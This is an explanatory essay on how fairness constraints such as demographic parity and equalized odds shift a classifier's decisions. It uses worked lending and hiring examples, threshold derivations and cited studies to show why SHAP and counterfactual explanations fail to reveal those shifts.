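# Explaining how fairness constraints change a model's decisions

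## What a fairness constraint is, and what there is to explain

A fairness constraint requires a model's decisions to meet a stated measure of equality between groups of people, exactly or within some tolerance. The model here is a statistical rule that software derives from past cases. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules to help decide whom to approve, interview or release. These rules can reproduce inequalities in the past cases, and the constraint is meant to prevent that by changing who gets the favourable decision. Under the constraint, some people gain an approval they would not otherwise have had, and others lose one. Explaining a fairness constraint means showing which decisions it changed and how, whereas most established explanation methods account for one decision of one finished model.

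### Scores, thresholds and two measures of equality

A lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Its model uses what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history, to calculate a score, which estimates the probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, derives the threshold from the costs of error. If a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, the best threshold is a probability of 1/2. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, which would put the threshold at 6/7.

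The protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions are not supposed to depend unfairly. Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, takes account of how people turn out. It holds when two rates match across groups: the true positive rate, here the share of eventual repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves. (Many credit models predict default, so that "positive" means the bad outcome and the two rates swap meaning. Here it always means approval.)

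The counts below, for an invented lender with 100 applicants in each of two groups, satisfy equalized odds and violate demographic parity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| All approvals | 56 (56%) | 44 (44%) |

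The twelve-point gap arises because the groups have different base rates, the shares of each group who would repay. When both error rates match across groups, the gap in approvals equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, times the difference in base rates: (80% − 20%) × (60% − 40%) = 12%. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make the model useless. So the two measures usually conflict. To close the gap, the lender could approve twelve more people from group B, but only eight repayers there have not already been approved. At least four of the twelve would default, and group B's error rates would no longer match group A's.

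Practitioners allow some difference between groups' approval rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports two common conventions: a gap between the rates below 0.1, and a ratio between them of at least 0.8, which comes from American employment guidance. The invented lender fails both, with a gap of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.79.

Both measures are open to dispute. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can reach demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that a perfect predictor violates the measure whenever base rates differ. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but equalized odds uses the recorded outcome as the standard of merit. *Classification* points out that matching error rates achieves little where that outcome itself reflects past injustice.

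### Where the constraint enters

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs produces a group-blind model. Such a model may not satisfy either measure, because other features that correlate with the attribute can act as proxies for it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female. One such feature is only weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and a model can combine them to predict sex quite accurately.

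Developers therefore intervene more directly, at one of three stages. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on such methods and sorted them by stage, counting some under more than one.

Pre-processing, used in 123 of the publications, alters the training data. In a technique called massaging, the developer finds past cases close to the line between approval and refusal and switches some of their labels, in equal numbers each way. In-processing, used in 212 publications, alters the training objective. The developer adds a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, or limits the gap, and training looks for the most accurate model under that condition.

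Post-processing leaves the finished model unchanged and alters how the lender uses its output, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. Only 56 publications used it, although it has the practical advantage that a lender can apply it to a model bought from a vendor. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the adjusted decision depends only on the applicant's score and group, and sometimes on chance.

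### What an explanation of a prediction does

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and gives each feature a positive or negative share of that difference. The shares add up exactly to the difference. Each share is a Shapley value, the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. If the model is a weighted sum of its features and the features are independent, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value for that feature.

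A counterfactual explanation describes a change, ideally as small as possible, that would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they tie this last purpose to "the current decision-making model".

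That specification matters here because both methods take the model as given. If someone has already imposed a fairness constraint on the model, SHAP divides up the output of the constrained model, and the counterfactual holds that model fixed.

### Three questions from a refused applicant

Suppose Robin applies for a loan and the lender refuses. Robin could reasonably ask:

- Why did you refuse me?
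- Would you have refused me without the fairness constraint?
- By what rule did the constraint change my result?

Give the lender a very simple model. It adds up points for income, years in the current job and missed payments. The average applicant scores 60, and 60 or more earns approval. The protected attribute is sex. Men in the lender's records have spent longer in their current jobs than women, so job tenure is a proxy for sex, and the lender has used in-processing to train a model with a smaller gap in approvals. In the baseline model, the one without the constraint, each year of tenure was worth 2 points. In the constrained model it is worth 0.8. Robin is a man with eleven years in the same job, a lowish income and two missed payments. The SHAP attributions for both models are easy to work out:

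| | Baseline model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Income of £34,000 (average £40,000) | −3 | −3 |
| Eleven years in job (average six) | +10 | +4 |
| Two missed payments (average one) | −5 | −5 |
| Robin's score | 62 | 56 |
| Decision | approve | refuse |

A lender that applies SHAP to the model it actually uses will give Robin the right-hand column, which correctly answers "why did you refuse me?" The missed payments took off five points, the income took off three, and the long tenure added four. But tenure appears there as a point in Robin's favour, even though the cut in the credit for tenure, from ten points to four, is the entire reason that an approval became a refusal. Nobody could discover this from the right-hand column alone. A counterfactual explanation would be that Robin would have got the loan with an income of £42,000 or one fewer missed payment.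 That is also true, and useful for the next application, but it doesn't show the effect of the constraint either.

Whether the lender would have refused Robin without the constraint is also a counterfactual question, but it involves changing the model rather than the person, whom Wachter and colleagues vary. The last line of the left-hand column gives the answer. Finding the rule requires comparing the columns row by row and knowing that the weight on tenure fell because tenure is correlated with sex.

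The attribution would have been even less help if the lender had used post-processing. Robin's score would stay at 62 and the threshold for men would rise to 64. The lender would still refuse Robin, but SHAP would return the left-hand column with and without the constraint, because the score would be the same. An attribution computed on the final decision, with sex among the inputs, would give sex some share of the result, but it would not show that the threshold for men used to be 60.

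Real models shift in similar ways. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained four types of model with and without an equalized odds constraint, using data on urinary infections in young children, bleeding in heart patients, and reoffending. They ranked each model's features by average SHAP value and measured the correlation between the rankings with and without the constraint, where 1 means that the order did not change. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as Robin's lender does, the correlation stayed at 0.95 or above on all three datasets. For neural networks it fell to 0.67 on the reoffending data and 0.61 on the infection data, though I would not rely on the last figure.

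The constrained network there detected fewer than 2% of infections, down from about half before the constraint, so its ranking describes a model that no clinic would use.

A change in the attribution for the protected attribute also doesn't reliably show how much a model's decisions have changed. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) took a model that predicts income from census data and retrained it until sex had no direct influence on its output. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the original and retrained models agreed on more than 98% of test cases. The gap between the sexes in favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model used marital status and family relationship as proxies for sex.

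### What an explanation of the constraint needs

Explaining what a fairness constraint changed requires comparing the constrained model with a baseline. With post-processing, the lender already has the baseline, which is the same score with a single threshold. With pre-processing or in-processing, someone has to train a second model on the original data without the constraint. The explanation depends on which two models are compared, because many models can perform about equally well and still refuse different applicants, as *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) documents.

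A fairness constraint can also introduce chance into decisions. Narla found that a widely used post-processing tool gave different outputs on identical runs because it randomises some decisions to hit the required rates. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable. But for an applicant whose decision was randomised, the accurate answer to "would you have refused me without the constraint?" may be that the constraint changed the probability of refusal.

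Begley and colleagues keep the original model and learn a correction to add to it. A developer can then compute attributions for the original model, the correction and their sum. Because Shapley values are additive, the first two sets of attributions add up to the third.

Comparing decisions case by case shows changes that group totals can miss. If approvals in group B rise from 44 to 50, six people may have gained a loan, or sixteen may have gained one while ten lost one. *Reranking individuals* (2024) describes this kind of reshuffling within groups, including among the people the constraint is supposed to help. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) offers a simple measure of it, the intervention rate, which is the probability that the constrained decision differs from the baseline decision, for everyone or within one group.

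Comparison with the baseline can also show that a constraint has increased disparity. Narla applied group thresholds in eight evaluations, from lending to education. Among the 14 combinations of model and dataset with a large initial gap in approval rates, the constraint reduced disparity in nine. Among the four with almost no initial gap, it increased disparity in three. Four is a tiny sample, and all five failures in the large-gap cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on separate data. Still, a lender cannot assume that a constrained model is fairer without checking it against the baseline.

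The explanation also needs a unit, the kind of thing to which it traces the change. For Robin, the lender might choose any of these:

- a threshold: the cut-off for men rose from 60 to 64
- a feature: a year of job tenure now earns 0.8 points, where it used to earn 2
- a causal pathway: the constraint weakened the route from sex through career breaks to job tenure and so to the score
- training examples: certain past loans, relabelled or given more weight, pulled the model away from tenure
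- a group of people: most of those who lost an approval were long-serving employees with a recent missed payment

Some of these are alternatives. For example, a lender that only moved a threshold has no changed feature weight to report. Others can describe the same constraint at different levels of detail.

Which unit is useful depends on the audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the roles people play around a model, including its creators, its examiners and the people it affects. A developer wants to improve the model, and can use feature weights and training examples. An auditor has to check whether the model complies with a rule, so the changed decisions and their distribution across groups matter more. Robin wants to know about one decision, and perhaps to challenge it. These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders'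 fear that applicants who understand a model will game it. A fairness constraint adds a further difficulty, because a lender that tells Robin about the higher threshold for men also gives Robin grounds for complaint.

Another possible audience is the official who sees a model's recommendation and makes the final decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people without professional expertise decide invented parole cases alone, with an AI system's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they worked alone. The chart's own effect is the difference between recommendations with and without it, and that improvement was marginal. The bias figures were randomly generated, so the experiment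 measured how people respond to a warning about bias, regardless of its accuracy.

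## How a constraint moves the decision threshold

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to impose demographic parity if the scores are true probabilities and the lender can use the protected attribute when it decides, which the law may forbid. A short calculation gives the right thresholds and the accuracy lost by imposing the constraint.

### Deriving the thresholds

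Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, q. Approving the applicant is correct with probability q, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − q. Approving instead of refusing therefore adds q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, to the expected number of correct decisions. This is positive when q is above 1/2, so 1/2 is the unconstrained threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad.

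Now limit the gap in approval rates between groups A and B, where A has the higher rate. Write p_A and p_B for the groups' shares of all applicants. With N applicants, one more approval in group A raises that group's approval rate by 1/(N × p_A), so a single approval moves the rate more in a small group than in a large one. Lagrange's method turns the limit into a charge. The lender picks a number t, the multiplier, and maximises

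accuracy − t × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B)

with no other condition. This is easy, because the expression splits into a separate amount for each applicant. Leaving out the common factor 1/N, an approval in group A contributes 2q − 1 − t/p_A, and an approval in group B contributes 2q − 1 + t/p_B. The lender should approve exactly those applicants whose contribution is positive:

- in group A, those with q above 1/2 + t/(2p_A)
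- in group B, those with q above 1/2 − t/(2p_B)

The lender starts at t = 0 and raises t until the gap falls to the limit. If the gap is already within the limit at t = 0, t stays at zero and no decision changes. No other rule with the same gap or a smaller one can be more accurate, because it would then give the expression above a higher value, and these thresholds already maximise that expression.

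*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) showed that the best rule under such a constraint compares the probability with a threshold that varies from person to person. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gave the explicit formula and related t to the permitted gap. ("Bayes-optimal" means the most accurate rule possible when the true probabilities are known.) The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result for finding the most powerful statistical test at a given rate of false alarms. Finding the best rule under a fairness constraint has the same structure, with accuracy in place of power and the gap in place of false alarms.

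With more than two groups, each group a has its own value t_a and a threshold of 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), and under exact parity the t values sum to zero. Parity requires all groups to have the same approval rate, but the lender still chooses that rate. Raising it slightly in every group changes accuracy in proportion to the sum of the t values, so when the sum is zero, the lender cannot improve accuracy by changing the common rate.

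If the two errors have different costs, the constraint moves the thresholds from a different starting point, such as 6/7 in the lending example from *Classification*.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a lender has two groups of applicants of equal size. The probabilities of repayment are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B, a gap of 25 points. The lender's decisions are correct 71.25% of the time.

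Each group's share is 1/2, so the formula gives thresholds of 0.5 + t for group A and 0.5 − t for group B. The approval rates are then (0.5 − t)/0.8 in group A and (0.3 + t)/0.8 in group B. The rates are equal when t = 0.1, which gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, and the lender approves 50% of each group.

Applicants in group A with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6 lose an approval, and applicants in group B with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 gain one. Each band covers 0.1 of a range 0.8 wide, so one person in eight gets a different decision in each group. Reversing a decision right at 0.5 doesn't change expected accuracy, and reversing one at 0.6 or 0.4 lowers it by 0.2, so the average drop is 0.1 per reversed decision. Since one eighth of decisions are reversed, overall accuracy falls by 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points, to 70%.

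Other thresholds also produce parity but reduce accuracy more. The lender could leave group A's threshold alone and lower group B's to 0.3, which would approve 62.5% of both groups. This would change exactly as many decisions, but all of them would be in group B, some would be far from the original threshold, and accuracy would fall by 2.5 points. An applicant in group A might well prefer this version. The formula accounts only for accuracy, so an explanation that calls the thresholds "optimal" should say that accuracy was the objective.

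Group size also affects how far each threshold moves. Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%, with the same probabilities as before. Parity now requires t = 0.064, which puts the thresholds at 0.54 and 0.34. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far, and the decision changes for 20% of group B and 5% of group A. Accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Keeping the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.4 would also give parity, but accuracy would fall by 1.25 points.

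### The multiplier as a price

A lender does not have to close the gap completely. With equal groups, a permitted gap of g requires t = 0.1 − 0.4g, and accuracy falls by 1.25 × t².

| Permitted gap (points) | t | Thresholds, A and B | Changed decisions | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 5% | 0.20 |
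| 10 | 0.06 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 7.5% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 12.5% | 1.25 |

The multiplier t is the rate at which accuracy rises as the permitted gap widens. At parity t is 0.1, so permitting a gap of one point recovers about 0.1 points of accuracy (exactly 0.098, because t falls slightly as the gap widens). At a gap of 20 points, t is only 0.02. Narrowing the gap from 25 points to 20 loses a ninth as much accuracy as narrowing it from 5 points to zero.

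Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, for demographic parity and similar measures, each equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This happens because a decision-maker, like the lender in the example, reverses its least certain decisions first and has to move on to clearer cases as the limit tightens. In the 2022 report by Zeng and colleagues, the best possible accuracy on simulated data was 78.2% with a permitted gap of 0.30, 77.2% at 0.20, 75.5% at 0.10 and 73.5% at zero, so the last reduction of 0.10 lowered accuracy twice as much as the first.

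For an individual, the table shows how strict the constraint had to be to change the result. An applicant in group A with a probability of 0.57 is approved if the permitted gap is above 7.5 points and refused if it is below that. A refused applicant who asks "would you have refused me without the constraint?" learns more from this figure than from a plain no.

### Equalized odds

In the example, the baseline also violates equalized odds. It approves 78% of eventual repayers in group A and 61% in group B, and 39% of eventual defaulters in group A and 22% in group B. The thresholds that give demographic parity, 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, reverse both gaps. With them, the model approves 67% of repayers in group A and 75% in group B, and 25% of defaulters in group A and 33% in group B.

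Equalized odds places limits on two gaps, so it needs two multipliers. Under demographic parity, every approval in group A carries the same charge, whether or not the applicant goes on to repay. Under equalized odds, approvals of repayers and approvals of defaulters carry separate charges. Write u for the charge on approving a repayer in a given group and v for the charge on approving a defaulter. An approval is then worth (1 − u)q − (1 + v)(1 − q), and the threshold becomes a ratio:

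(1 + v) / (2 + v − u)

Zeng and colleagues derive this form, in which each adjustment is a multiplier divided by the share of all applicants who belong to the group and have the outcome in question. The adjustments have opposite signs in the two groups.

The thresholds here are about 0.567 for group A and 0.433 for group B. In group A, approving a repayer now counts as a gain of 0.89 and approving a defaulter as a loss of 1.16, where both used to count as 1. In group B, the gain is 1.16 and the loss is 0.89. The lender now approves 71% of repayers and 29% of defaulters in both groups, but overall approval rates still differ, at 54% for group A and 46% for group B. Accuracy falls by 0.56 points, less than half the drop under demographic parity. Explaining the change through these weights is somewhat harder to follow than saying "the cut-off rose by 0.1", though a lender that already thinks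 about the relative cost of bad loans may find it natural.

A single threshold in each group is not always enough, because it sets both of the group's error rates at once, and there may be no pair of thresholds at which both rates match across groups. Hardt and colleagues' method then decides some cases at random. Demographic parity can also require randomisation if many applicants share a score that falls on the threshold. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) allows for this by describing the optimal rule as a threshold for each group, with possible randomisation at the threshold.

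### Several protected attributes

A lender may have to consider both sex and race. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Independent fairness compares men with women, and separately compares racial groups. Intersectional fairness compares every combination, such as Black women and white men. Independent fairness can hide large differences between these combinations. If a lender approves 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equal in size, each sex and each race has an approval rate of 50%.

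Under intersectional demographic parity, each combination of attributes has its own multiplier and threshold, so the lender cannot split the change in a Black woman's threshold into a part for race and a part for sex. Under independent fairness, each attribute has its own set of multipliers and the shifts add up, so the lender could tell her that the constraint on sex lowered her threshold by 0.03 and the constraint on race lowered it by another 0.05. A given multiplier also moves the thresholds of intersectional groups further, because these groups are smaller and the group's share is in the denominator of the formula.

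### Penalties and mixtures of models

In-processing sets no explicit group thresholds, but the same multiplier applies. Yang and colleagues prove that minimising error under a limit on the gap is equivalent, for suitable weights, to minimising error plus a weighted penalty on the gap. A developer who trains a model with a penalty therefore chooses the weight and finds out the gap afterwards. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.06 times the gap leaves a gap of ten points, and any weight above 0.1 closes it. The same weight would leave a different gap with different applicants, so readers can't tell from the weight alone how strict the constraint was.

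The equivalence is less exact in real training. The gap changes abruptly when an applicant crosses the threshold, which most training methods cannot handle, so developers often substitute a smoother quantity. The weight on that quantity isn't exactly the penalty on the gap itself.

A popular alternative keeps the gap as it is and searches for the multipliers. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a game between two players. In each round, one player trains the best classifier for the current multipliers. This step reduces to an ordinary training problem with errors weighted differently across groups, so standard software can solve it. The other player then raises the multipliers on any limits that classifier breaks. After enough rounds, neither player can gain much by changing strategy. The method returns the average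 of all the rounds, which is a set of classifiers with a probability attached to each. The system decides each case by drawing one classifier at random according to those probabilities.

Such a mixture is harder to explain than a pair of thresholds. Suppose that in the worked example the game ends with two classifiers, each with probability 1/2. One uses thresholds of 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B, which favours group A by 12.5 points. The other uses 0.65 and 0.35, which favours group B by the same amount, so the average gap is zero. But every applicant in group A between 0.55 and 0.65, one in eight of the group, has a 50% chance of approval, and so does everyone in group B between 0.35 and 0.45. A SHAP attribution for the classifier the system drew would not reflect this random draw.

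*Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) notes that a randomised classifier can look capricious if each person gets one attempt, and that people can exploit it if they get several. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, adds that the system must store every model from the game to make predictions. A second version of Agarwal and colleagues' method avoids both problems by trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the single model with the best trade-off, which is feasible when there are few constraints. A lender that expects to explain individual decisions has good reason to prefer this version, even if the single model misses the limit slightly.

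Allowing randomisation guarantees that the game has an equilibrium. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), which extends the game to decisions with more than two outcomes, treats the random draw as what game theory calls a mixed strategy.

Some fairness measures do not fit this scheme. Predictive parity, for example, requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. The number of approved applicants depends on the decision rule, so the measure does not split into a fixed amount per person. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that Agarwal and colleagues' framework cannot handle predictive parity for this reason, and instead solves a series of simpler problems with fixed limits for each group.

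### A score for each decision

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, restate the threshold rule as a rule for when to reverse individual baseline decisions. Reversing a decision narrows or widens the gap. It also reduces accuracy in proportion to the model's confidence, which is the probability that the baseline decision is correct minus the probability that it is wrong. The bias score is the effect on the gap divided by the confidence. For demographic parity, the best rule reverses a decision when the multiplier times the bias score is greater than 1.

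In the worked example with equal groups, each reversal that helps has an effect of 1/p = 2 (again leaving out 1/N). The multiplier at parity is 0.1, so the lender reverses decisions with scores above 10.

| Applicant | Baseline decision | Confidence | Bias score | Decision at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 0.57 | approve | 0.14 | 14.3 | refuse |
| Group A, 0.90 | approve | 0.80 | 2.5 | approve |
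| Group B, 0.45 | refuse | 0.10 | 20 | approve |
| Group B, 0.70 | approve | 0.40 | −5 | approve |

The last applicant has a negative score because refusing a member of group B would widen the gap. The score necessarily produces the same decisions as the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, but it puts everyone on a single scale, so an auditor could list the decisions in the order in which a tightening constraint would reverse them. The score also shows why these changes fall on borderline cases. However, it measures how efficiently the lender can narrow the gap by reversing a decision, so a high score is not evidence that the original decision was unfair to that person.

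For equalized odds, each decision needs two scores, one for each error rate, so decisions no longer fall on a single scale. The rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of its two scores exceeds 1. On simulated data, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed at a permitted gap of 0.15 returned to the baseline when they tightened the limit to 0.01. A person approved at baseline could therefore be rejected under a mild constraint but approved under a strict one.

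*Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* uses the term slack-consistency for the requirement that each person's decision should change in only one direction as the permitted gap widens. The paper proves that non-randomised thresholds can violate this requirement even when the scores are perfect for each group. When slack-consistency fails, an explanation has to state the exact limit in force, because the applicant cannot infer what the decision would have been under a slightly looser limit.

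### When the probabilities are wrong

Every result so far assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities. A real lender has only estimates, and the effects of errors in them can be hard to see. Suppose that in the worked example the model overstates every probability in group B by 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender sees a gap in approval rates of only 12.5 points, and closes it with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45. Approval rates do become equal, since counting approvals does not require correct probabilities. But the lender calculates a loss of 0.31 points of accuracy, while the true loss is 0.94, three times as much.

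*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) shows that the accuracy a lender loses by adjusting an imperfect score, compared with the best fair rule, is bounded by the average distance between the score and the true probability. If the score is calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay, then the adjusted rule is the best fair rule that anyone could build from that score. A lender can and should test calibration by group before it reports a multiplier as a measure of the accuracy lost to fairness.

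Finite data also cause errors in the thresholds. Zeng and colleagues aimed for a gap of zero on simulated data with 20,000 training cases, and got an average gap of 0.013 on new cases. Chen and colleagues had mixed results with real data. On 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they predicted whether annotators had labelled a face as having a big nose. They cut the larger of the two differences in error rates between the sexes from 44.9 points to 1.7, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On COMPAS, a set of 5,278 criminal records with race as the protected attribute, accuracy dropped sharply and the gaps on new cases were far from the limits they had set, which they attribute to the small dataset.

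Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, object that many earlier guarantees hold only as the sample size approaches infinity. Their adjustment keeps the fairness gap within the limit with a probability the user sets in advance, for any data distribution.

A model can also fall short of the optimum because of its form. Retraining a points system like the one Robin's lender uses can change the order of applicants within a group, which moving a threshold never does. For example, another man had the same baseline score as Robin but has been in his job for six years, which is the average. Any threshold for men treats the two alike, but the retrained model scores Robin six points lower than the other man.

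## Corrections that work through proxies

Robin's lender used sex to train its model but not to make decisions, so its correction worked through a proxy, job tenure. Many lenders and employers do the same because the law or a lack of data keeps the protected attribute out of their decisions. The best such rule resembles the group thresholds, but it relies on a guess about each applicant's group, and that guess can hurt members of the group the constraint is meant to help.

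### The best rule when the group is hidden

When the lender knows the group, each approval in group A carries a charge of t/p_A and each approval in group B earns a credit of t/p_B. A group-blind lender doesn't know which of these applies. It can only use the applicant's features, x, to estimate the probability of each group, P(A|x) and P(B|x), and apply the average charge. It should then approve applicants whose probability of repayment, given those features, is above

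1/2 + (t/2) × [P(A|x)/p_A − P(B|x)/p_B]

Zeng and colleagues derive this rule, which reduces to the group thresholds if the features identify the group with certainty. If the features give no information about this applicant's group, the bracketed term is zero and the threshold stays at 1/2.

In the worked example with two equal groups, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 produced parity. Suppose the lender can no longer use group membership, but its other features predict repayment just as well without it. The lender also knows each applicant's brand of phone, which is unrelated to repayment, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B use brand X. Among applicants with repayment probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the groups overlap, a brand X user has an 80% chance of belonging to group A. The bracket is then 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.6t for brand X users and 0.5 − 0.6t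 for everyone else. Parity now requires t = 0.28.

| At parity | Lender knows the group | Lender infers it from the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.60 (A) and 0.40 (B) | 0.67 (brand X) and 0.33 (other) |
| Multiplier t | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Changed decisions | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy lost (points) | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Members of group B who lose an approval | none | 4.2% |

The baseline model and the group thresholds would both approve a member of group B who uses brand X and has a 0.6 probability of repaying. The group-blind rule refuses this person because its threshold for brand X has risen to 0.67. Under the same rule, a member of group A who uses another brand and has a 0.4 probability of repaying gains a loan.

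If the lender instead guessed each applicant's group from the phone and applied the old thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, a ten-point gap would remain, because the guess is wrong for one person in five. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem for models that predict a quantity, such as a grade. Correcting by guessed group generally fails to produce parity, and the best group-blind prediction depends on the same bracketed expression as the rule above.

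Removing the phone from the data makes the result worse. The only clue to an applicant's group is then the probability of repayment, since everyone above 0.8 belongs to group A and everyone below 0.2 to group B. The most accurate group-blind rule with equal approval rates approves applicants between 0.5 and 0.8, refuses those between 0.8 and 0.9, and approves those between 0.1 and 0.2. This rule loses 8.75 points of accuracy, and no lender would adopt it.

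### Hair length and hiring

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the finished model. They generated 2,000 hiring records in which only work experience affected who was hired, and candidates needed about ten years of it for an even chance. Men averaged eleven years of experience and women five, so employers had hired far more men. The records also included hair length, which did not affect hiring but was longer on average for women.

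A model trained on 70% of the records, using an existing method that limits the correlation between decisions and sex, hired men and women at nearly equal rates when tested on the rest. It did this by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience because of their hair, though the unconstrained model would have hired them. It also hired several long-haired men with less experience than the unconstrained model required.

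Group-blind rules cannot be more accurate than the best group-specific thresholds. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a group-blind rule accepts the same share of each group, it can match the accuracy of those thresholds only by making the same decisions. The result still holds if the employer also requires that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose a favourable decision.

### Admissions and public data

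The hair example is artificial, so Lipton and colleagues turned to about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections, then trained models on half the data.

The remaining features predicted sex only weakly. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using them would have identified the woman 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The constraint, which was meant to help women, still worked through these features. Among roughly 4,500 test cases, it turned 43 admissions into rejections. Most of those 43 applicants were men, as intended, but five were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

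The constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, the most this method could achieve. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% by giving up less than one more point of accuracy.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The protected attribute was sex in the income and credit datasets and marital status in the others. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means the rates are equal.

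| Dataset | No constraint | Group-blind constraint | Group thresholds, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Marketing | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee departures | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer departures | 49 | 84 | 100 |

In the income and credit data, the constraint moved the ratio slightly further from parity, and in the credit data accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. These failures reflect the particular method as much as its blindness to group, since it relies on an approximation and has no guarantee of accuracy. The theorem applies to every group-blind method, though it assumes the decision-maker knows the true probabilities.

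### What the attribution leaves out

Suppose one of the rejected women in the hiring example asks why she didn't get the job. SHAP, applied to the constrained model, would give her short hair a negative share. As in Robin's case, this explanation is accurate but doesn't show the effect of the constraint. She would probably conclude that the employer had always preferred long hair, or that the model had learned a prejudice from the old records. Both conclusions would be wrong, because hair length has essentially no weight in the baseline model.

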